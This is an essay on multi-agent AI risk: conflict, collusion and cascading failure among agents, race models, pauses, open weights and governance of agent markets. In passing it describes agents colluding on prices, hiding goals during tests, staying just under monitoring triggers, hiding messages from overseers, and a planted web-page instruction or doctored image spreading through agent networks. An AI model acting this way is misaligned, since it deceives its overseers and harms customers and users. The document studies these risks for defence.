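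Accelerationists have a stronger argument when they warn about the dangers of ending competition. Removing competitive pressure altogether would require an authority strong enough to restrain every company and country. That would come close to Bostrom's singleton, with no alternative if it failed. The reasoning in *Gradual Disempowerment* applies to that authority too. If it got its revenue from AI and used AI to keep order, it would depend on its citizens as little as any production web would. There are options between unlimited competition and a single ruler, though. The Montreal Protocol left companies free to compete over refrigerators and only stopped them from using chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer. A similar agreement on AI could limit how far companies exclude people from decisions and leave them free to compete over everything else, if governments could find a way to measure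 and check that exclusion.

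## Conflict and cascading failure among AI agents

An AI can serve its owner faithfully and still help to cause a disaster, because its actions interact with those of other people's AIs. Two countries' AI advisers can both give sound advice and still bring about a war that neither country wanted. Thousands of trading programs can each follow sensible rules and together crash a market. Failures like these can happen within minutes, whereas competition would take years to push people out of the economy.

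*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want from them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two delivery robots block each other in a doorway |
| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | Cooperation | Two fishing companies' AIs empty a lake |
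| Collusion | The same or different | Competition | Rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven conditions that make failures among AI agents more likely. Some agents know things that others don't, and promises are hard to trust. Small changes spread through networks, and agents that adapt to one another can become unstable. Training and competition may select for bad traits, groups may develop abilities or goals that no member has, and connections between agents give attackers new ways to break in.

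### The same goal and different habits

AI agents can fail together when they follow different conventions, even if each convention, such as driving on the left, is safe when everyone follows it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with AI drivers. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each scene to both copies, and each then chose an action. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

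The researchers built the conflict into the training, so the result doesn't show how often real cars would block an ambulance. But each model was following its own country's rules, and testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

More capable AIs should be able to solve most coordination problems among agents with the same goal. Such agents have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. Hammond and colleagues expect these problems to remain mainly where agents lack the time or resources to communicate. They are less hopeful about conflict, which could get worse as AIs become more capable.

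### Why loyal AIs might fight

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. War and overfishing both fit this definition. Another example would be an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which helps the user but is bad for everyone else if many assistants do it.

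War matters most for existential risk. Fearon argues that rational opponents fight because of hidden information or promises that nobody can trust. Both reasons apply to AIs that advise governments as well as to AIs that fight for themselves.

Suppose two countries both claim a gas field worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and both countries' AIs estimate that the first country has a 60% chance of winning. The first country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the second can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

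Now suppose the first country's AI finds a flaw in the second's air defences. The second country doesn't know about it and still puts its rival's chance at 60%.

| First country's estimate of its chance | Least it will accept | Most the second will give up | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 75% | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| 85% | 75 | 70 | None |

In general, let *S* be the value of the prize, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the costs of war to each side, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the two sides' estimates of the first country's chance. A deal is possible only if

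*c*₁ + *c*₂ ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*S*.

Here the costs add up to 20, so the range closes once the estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. The first country could announce that it has a secret advantage, but a country without one would say the same. If the first country proved its claim by revealing the flaw, the second would repair it. The second country could offer more in case the claim was true, but it would concede too much whenever its rival was bluffing.

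Even when neither side has a secret, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting can disappear if nobody can enforce a promise. Suppose both again put the first country's chance of winning at 60%, but expect its AI to improve so fast that the chance will be 85% next year. The first country could then reopen any deal and insist on at least 75, leaving the second with at most 25. The second can expect 30 from fighting now, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent split of 60 to 40, but the first country has no way to bind itself to one.

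Neither war requires a misaligned AI. Each adviser reports the odds honestly and recommends what is best for its own country, and better alignment with its government would not change the advice.

### Whether AI would make deals easier

AI could help with private information. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AIs could search through many more possible deals than human negotiators, act as mediators, and check that both sides keep an agreement. Cryptography and code that others can read might also let a country prove one fact without revealing the rest. In the gas field example, a neutral program could inspect the flaw, confirm the 85% estimate and erase everything else. The second country would then give up as much as 95 to avoid a war it would probably lose, so both sides would again accept any deal from 75 to 95.

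Both governments would have to trust the program, and most of the research on such methods is still theoretical. AI may also create more secrets that lose their value once revealed, such as software flaws. AIs that are better at reading an opponent may also be better at bluffing.

Making promises credible looks harder. Rapid AI progress can shift the balance of power within a year of a deal, which gives the side that expects to weaken a reason to strike early. A mechanism that commits an AI to a peace agreement could also commit it to a threat, and an AI that can't back down is dangerous if it has misjudged its opponent. Hammond and colleagues stress that these problems come from incentives, so greater intelligence won't necessarily remove them. They compare advanced AIs to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

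### Experiments with groups of language models

Several experiments have put language models in situations where they could gain by harming the group. In a benchmark called GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues describe, agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if together they took too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. Once one agent took too much, others often did the same.

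Another team had language models run eight simulated countries. All five models escalated conflicts in some form, even when the countries started on neutral terms and had peaceful options. A simulated war has no real consequences, so models advising real governments might behave differently, but armed forces are already testing language models for military planning.

The choice of model also matters. In a third experiment, populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated game in which successful strategies passed to the next generation. The Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini agents were often below 60%. This suggests that developers can influence how cooperative their agents are. But each population used only one model, so the result doesn't show how cooperative agents would fare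 among less cooperative ones.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. A stronger model would probably be better at working out how many fish can be taken from a lake without depleting it. Whether it would also be slower to go to war is less clear, because escalation can be a reasonable choice for an agent that distrusts its opponent.

### How one error spreads

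On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a fund selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. Its program sold in proportion to how much others had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster and pushed the price down further.

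Later studies concluded that the high-speed programs made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The danger came from each program's output becoming another's input, even though no program had acted against its owner's instructions. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped break this feedback loop, and prices regained most of their losses within about half an hour.

Text can deteriorate gradually as it passes along a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might look tolerable to someone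 checking a single step.

The test is harsh because a joke version of an article may leave out a detail without getting anything wrong, and the question about that detail is then marked as a failure. An agent that could consult the original would also avoid much of the loss. But agents that summarise one another's work often won't have the original, and leaving out a warning can do as much harm as adding a false one.

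Whether a mistake dies out depends on how many other agents each mistaken agent misleads. If an agent sends its work to 20 others and each has a 4% chance of accepting a mistake, it misleads 0.8 agents on average. The mistake then reaches about five agents in total, including the first. If each agent sends its work to 30 others, with the same 4% chance, the average is 1.2 and the mistake can keep spreading. At the fiftieth step, it misleads about 9,100 new agents on average. The same arithmetic applies to the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile.

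If all 30 recipients run on the same model, they will catch or miss the same mistakes. Most errors will then stop immediately, but the rare one that gets through will reach every agent. Networks of AI agents are also likely to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people.

Attackers can use the same connections. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during routine exchanges. The time this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles every round, the infection reaches a thousand agents in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20.

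### From disaster to existential catastrophe

People rebuild after most disasters, but an existential catastrophe would have to prevent recovery. A war fought with nuclear or engineered biological weapons might do this. So might a failure that cut off power, food and communications everywhere at once, since no undamaged region would be left to send help.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower route to existential catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs, gradually weaken the systems that help a society cope, until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the usual view, the decisive hypothesis, that the catastrophe would be one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Bales's polycrisis is similar to the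 accumulative hypothesis.

A simple model shows how the timing of shocks could matter. A society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 with each shock, and can regain up to 6 a year. It recovers fully if shocks come every two years, but if they come every year, it loses a net 4 points a year and has 40 left after 15 years. A 50-point shock, which it could easily have survived at the start, would then destroy it.

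One objection is that societies usually recover from shocks. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed at least a third of its people, and Germany and Japan were rich again within a few decades of 1945. People also learn from shocks. If the society in the model learned to repair 10 points a year instead of 6, yearly shocks would never wear it down.

Those recoveries relied on surviving skills and, after 1945, on help from countries that had suffered less. AI could weaken both, because agents that share a model could fail in every country at once, and people who had left their power grids and supply chains to AI might no longer know how to run them. Even so, much more would have to go wrong for a collapse of institutions to become permanent, and there has never been a worldwide collapse, so we don't know whether people could rebuild after one. The accumulative hypothesis is more convincing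 as an account of how a society could become too weak to withstand a war or a takeover than as an account of a separate route to extinction.

### How experts rate the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One of the 24 risks was "multi-agent risks", which included conflict, collusion and cascading failure. 109 of the experts considered themselves knowledgeable about it.

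The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information as the five most severe risks. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern. The table compares estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

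| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts therefore put multi-agent risks in the same range as misalignment, which gets far more attention. But "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, both far short of extinction. The flash crash would have met the financial threshold for about half an hour, before prices recovered. The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other people do, and few had a record as forecasters.

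The ranking may understate the danger from multi-agent systems because the categories overlap. An expert who feared a war between AI-advised countries could have counted it under weapons. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Another expected many narrow AIs to cause many small misalignments over the next five years, so their estimate of the harm from misalignment was less all-or-nothing than it would be for a single superintelligence.

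### A danger that alignment leaves in place

Decelerationists have mostly argued that nobody knows how to align very capable AI, so their case weakens if researchers make progress on alignment. The risk of conflict gives them an argument that would still apply after such progress. It also weakens the case that more rivals make the world safer. Among three powers, there are three pairs that could go to war, and among ten there are 45. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic war each year, the total chance would be about 0.3% a year with three powers and 4.4% with ten. Real wars are far from independent because of alliances and deterrence, but extra rivals can add danger as well as protection.

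Accelerationists can answer that people can see these failures and correct them. After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. The driving problem appeared in a test of 40 trials, and a shared rule would fix it. Countries also fought over resources long before AI, so AI that helps them reach deals might prevent more wars than it causes.

This answer is convincing for failures that are obvious, limited and easy to stop. An article that loses a few facts with each rewrite may still read well, so nobody has a reason to look for the error. One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues feared that people would depend too heavily on millions of interacting agents to be able to switch them off and find the fault. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no one has that authority over two countries at war, and a nuclear war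 might leave nobody able to learn from it.

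## What changes for racing, pausing and regulation

A government that expects one AI to take control of everything must treat coming second in the race to build it as fatal. If several powerful AIs can coexist, a company that comes second loses market share and a country loses some influence, so rushing is harder to justify. The case for a pause, an open release or a safety rule also depends on how many powerful AIs there are.

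### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

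A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

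*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often, and so has less to lose by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *e* set to 0.5. A team that drops all precautions can make up for any gap in skill when µ is 1, but skill matters much more when µ is 4.

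| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams lowers the risk only when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own skill but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

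The model assumes a single winner. If several AIs can coexist, losing is less bad and *e* falls. In the formula above, the risk depends on *e* times *n*, so with µ at 1, ten teams with an *e* of 0.1 take full precautions, while two teams with an *e* of 1 run a 50% risk. Accelerationists can therefore argue that a crowded market is safer than two powers racing to control the world.

But when many AIs coexist, we can no longer assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If five companies each deploy an AI that has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, and their failures are independent, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 59%, about the same as with a single AI that has a 60% chance.

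The value of *e* also depends on what the racers believe. A government that thinks second place is fatal will cut corners as if *e* were 1, even if it is wrong. Decelerationists who warn that one AI will take everything may therefore make governments race harder.

### Two paradoxes

A team that can't win may still have a reason to race. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a follower survives if it is close enough behind the leader to finish its defence in time, and closing the gap denies the leader a decisive lead. Someone who expects any single winner to be dangerous could therefore favour a close race, even between developers they don't trust.

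In the race model, this protection comes with a higher risk of disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its own safety Δ lower than the leader's, but its AI would then be more likely to cause a disaster. If the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the runner-up gains nothing by doing so. With *e* at 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can set its safety at 0.8. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. A close race makes domination less likely, but this is worth the extra accidents only if people can recover from them.

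The other paradox is that defences that stop a misaligned AI from taking over also protect misaligned AIs from an aligned one. Suppose the leading AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. Strong defences are worth having if a lasting world of many AIs gives humanity better than a 30% chance of a good future. People who trust the leading developer may reasonably want weaker defences elsewhere than people who trust nobody, even if both groups agree about how dangerous AI is.

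### What a pause can reach

A pause is well suited to preventing a single AI from outgrowing every rival. Such an AI would probably come from one of the few laboratories with the largest computer clusters, and none of them can build it if they all stop training.

Pausing those laboratories would do much less about agents already in use. Companies could keep replacing staff, pricing programs could keep colluding, and open-weight models would still run on their owners' computers. The number of agents would probably grow too. If the cost of running a given AI kept falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same money would buy sixteen times as many agents after a two-year pause. Patchwork AGI might also arise without a new model if someone connected existing agents more effectively.

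A pause could still give institutions time to catch up. If a law takes two years to pass and the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, agents will be able to do tasks about a hundred times as long by the time it passes. During a pause, regulators could write rules for agents that already exist, insurers could collect accident records, and governments could negotiate. But companies would also come to depend more on the agents they have, so a pause would help only if institutions did this work.

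If one AI will take everything, a company that pauses alone lets its nearest rival build that AI, whereas if many AIs will coexist, the company loses only some revenue. Pausing alone is therefore easier to justify in a world of many AIs, but it also achieves less there.

### Amodei's pacing measures

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who calls this a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

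In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider controls on the pace of the frontier.

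The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. The wait would slow the process in which each AI builds the next, while letting companies keep using older AI for routine research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. This table shows the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

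| Waiting period, if kept up throughout takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining does far less, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, whereas a waiting period keeps the newest model out of that research. All these figures come from one group's forecasting model and have wide margins of error. The estimate for the longer waiting period also assumes the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

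A company that waits alone loses little at today's pace. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a rival with a 14-day lead is about 9% ahead. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make the rival four times as capable. The disadvantage of waiting voluntarily would therefore be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when waiting would matter most. This is a good reason to make waiting a legal requirement before then.

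Lifland thinks that even a legal requirement in one country would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

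Amodei also relies on competition to spread good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and those companies often take an interest in the same practices. This works only where several companies compete for staff, so it is an argument for having many developers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that its best practices are still far from good enough. Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up, but thinks a leader has more influence over other companies.

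### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends restraint but also competition, which it says "helps prevent a concentration of power". The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a comment of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if somebody independent judges them.

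OpenAI suggests basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next, its perplexity would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies would agree not to go below a set level.

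In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company by publishing its figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a model could improve at that stage without getting closer to the limit.

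Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit. The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't restrict.

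OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, telling everyone how capable each team is can raise or lower the risk. With two teams and *e* at 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when µ is 1, but raises it from 4.7% to 12% when µ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Companies also can't check that others are keeping to a shared limit unless they share some information.

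A limit on each model's perplexity also doesn't restrict how many copies may work together. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would count the same as one agent running the same model. Such a limit is a reasonable place to start for the danger from a single AI that improves itself, but to regulate large groups of agents, regulators would also need to know how many agents a company runs on one task and what the group can do.

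### Open weights

The dispute over open-weight models sets the fear of concentrated power against the fear of a lone attacker. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that Altman was worried about a few powerful players controlling AI. Releasing weights is the most direct remedy. Users with their own copy of a model can run it without a company's permission, and the company can't withdraw it or secretly change how it behaves. Outsiders can also study it. Ivanov could test OpenAI's proposal because the models in the study had public weights.

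People who have a model's weights still need computers to run it on. Someone who can run one copy has little power against a company that can run a million. Open weights therefore protect people better against being cut off from AI than against being outnumbered by it.

The case against releasing a model's weights is that users can remove its safeguards with further training, and no regulator can recall every copy. Suppose ten people want to use a model for a mass attack, and each has a 1% chance a year of succeeding with its unrestricted help. If all ten have the weights, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 10% a year. If they have to go through a company that blocks 99% of such attempts, the chance falls to about 0.1%. This calculation leaves out what the company, or a government that controlled it, might do with a monopoly.

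Open-weight models are too weak to restrain a company that is months ahead and improving quickly. When several companies are at a similar level, they already limit one another. Open weights are most useful as a check when the companies act together or answer to the same government.

Delaying open releases would reduce the conflict between the two aims. Open-weight models already trail the best closed models by some months, which gives defenders time to prepare. A law could set the delay and make it longer for biology, where defence is slower. But a law in one country wouldn't bind developers in another, and Moonshot and Z.ai, which make two of the strongest open-weight models, are Chinese.

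Closing access is easier to reverse than opening it, which is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. That reason weakens if the delay lets one company or government become too powerful for anyone to make it share.

### Rules for dealings between agents

Testing a model before release can show whether it helps people make weapons, but it would not have revealed the problem with the two AI drivers that blocked an ambulance. To address such failures, Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the market in which agents meet. Agents would work in a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world, under four layers of safeguards.

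| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit the harm agents can do to one another and to outsiders | Verified identities, deposits, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find trouble that the rules didn't foresee | Human overseers, searches for collusion |
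| Regulation | Hold people responsible | Liability, insurance, limits on monopoly |

Suppose a pension fund wants a report on a shipping company before buying its shares. It hires a team in which one agent coordinates three specialists. Before entering the market, each agent must resist attempts to manipulate it and show that an authorised person can stop it. Each then registers an identity tied to its legal owner and a role that limits what it can do. For example, the agent that runs code can reach the fund's private records only through a monitored gateway.

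The coordinating agent puts down a deposit. A smart contract, a program that pays out only when its conditions hold, sets the fee, the computing limit and the data the team may not use.

Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in a web page that makes agents double the company's reported revenue. The market's filters should remove the instruction. If they miss it and the false figure reaches the report, a separate AI judge compares the report with the company's filings and rejects it. The contract withholds the fee, and if an independent overseer finds the team negligent, the pension fund receives the deposit. Investigators can trace the mistake to the web page using a log that the agents can't alter.

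Other teams may have read the same page and told their clients to buy. A sudden jump in activity would set off a circuit breaker, which could slow down the busiest agents or, in a serious case, pause everything inessential until overseers find the cause. The overseers keep the exact triggers secret, since agents that knew them could keep their activity just below them. The negligent agent's owner is liable for losses, and the owner's insurer may charge more or refuse cover.

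The market can also charge for harm too small to justify a ban. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the amount of repetition.

Some argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single superintelligence, because overseers can watch and regulate the agents' transactions instead of having to understand one mind. This is plausible for transfers of money and data, which leave records, but less convincing if agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions.

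### Cost, enforcement and evidence

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents would be slower and more expensive than careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careless agents could then take over the market. They hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, as people do for safer cars, but they acknowledge that a complex task's risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

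People can't check every deal agents make. If agents made a million deals a day and each took a minute to check, checking them all would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Two people could check one deal in a thousand, but they would have a 99.9% chance of missing any particular dangerous deal. AI judges could check the rest, although an attacker might manipulate the judges.

The layers add much protection only if they fail for different reasons, as with Drexler's checkers, so the filter, the judge and the monitor should not all run on the same model.

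Enforcement is harder still, because agents don't have to use the regulated market. An owner could run an open-weight model on private computers and deal with other agents outside that market. Governments could require banks, cloud companies and public bodies to deal only with registered agents, which would make staying outside expensive. They would also need agreements with other countries to prevent safe havens.

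Liability is hard to assign when a harm has many causes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. But several agents can cause an accident even if none of their developers was careless. Tomašev and colleagues suggest following company law, which can hold a firm responsible without identifying the employee who caused the harm. That would work better for a team of agents with one owner than for thousands of agents that happened to trade with one another.

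A body with the power to pause every agent would be a target for a government, a company or the agents themselves, and whoever captured it could turn the safeguards against everyone else. Accelerationists have good reason to worry about this, because a market with one controller has the weakness that Bostrom feared in a singleton. Dividing control among several authorities would reduce the danger, but it would also delay an emergency pause.

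The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has tested the four layers together in a large economy of capable agents. Tomašev and colleagues also say many of their measures still need development. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for years, though, and researchers reduced collusion in small experiments by reading agents' private messages. Governments could start with limited markets where mistakes do little harm, such as office supplies, before allowing agents to run power grids under the same rules.

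### Institutions that govern agents

Two proposals build on governing the market instead of relying on each agent's good character. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents may acquire goals their developers never intended and hide them during tests. It proposes a "governance graph", a map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how investigators record and review evidence. Rewards and penalties would make obeying the rules an agent's best choice, whatever its hidden goal.

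How large the penalties must be depends on how often the authorities catch offenders. If an agent gains *G* by breaking a rule, faces a fine of *F* and has a probability *q* of being caught, the fine deters it when

*qF* > *G*.

A fine would have to exceed 2,000 to deter an agent that could gain 100 and had a 5% chance of being caught. Few small companies could afford deposits that large, so better detection would help competition more than bigger fines would. Fines also work only on an agent that needs money or has an owner who does. They can't deter an agent whose plan, if it succeeded, would leave nobody able to collect them.

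Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, focuses on dividing power and objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. In the pension fund example, one body would set the terms, the team would write the report and an independent body would check it before release. Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on AI agents succeeded 84% of the time on average. Today's agents may resist such attacks better, but that figure is a good reason not to rely on each agent's own defences.

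Ruan would enforce this separation with a blockchain and a digital token. The NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, is developing both, so it would benefit if others adopted the plan. The separation doesn't require a blockchain or token, because a court or an ordinary auditor could also keep the agent that does the work from approving it.

The three proposals overlap a good deal, but Tomašev and colleagues rely on many kinds of safeguard, Pierucci and colleagues on incentives for good behaviour, and Ruan on separating roles. Ruan's approach is the easiest to apply today, since a company can require a different developer's model to check its agents' work. Penalties will be easiest to test in markets where researchers can measure the harm. Pierucci and colleagues have begun with one such market, using their framework in a companion paper to stop pricing agents from colluding against customers.
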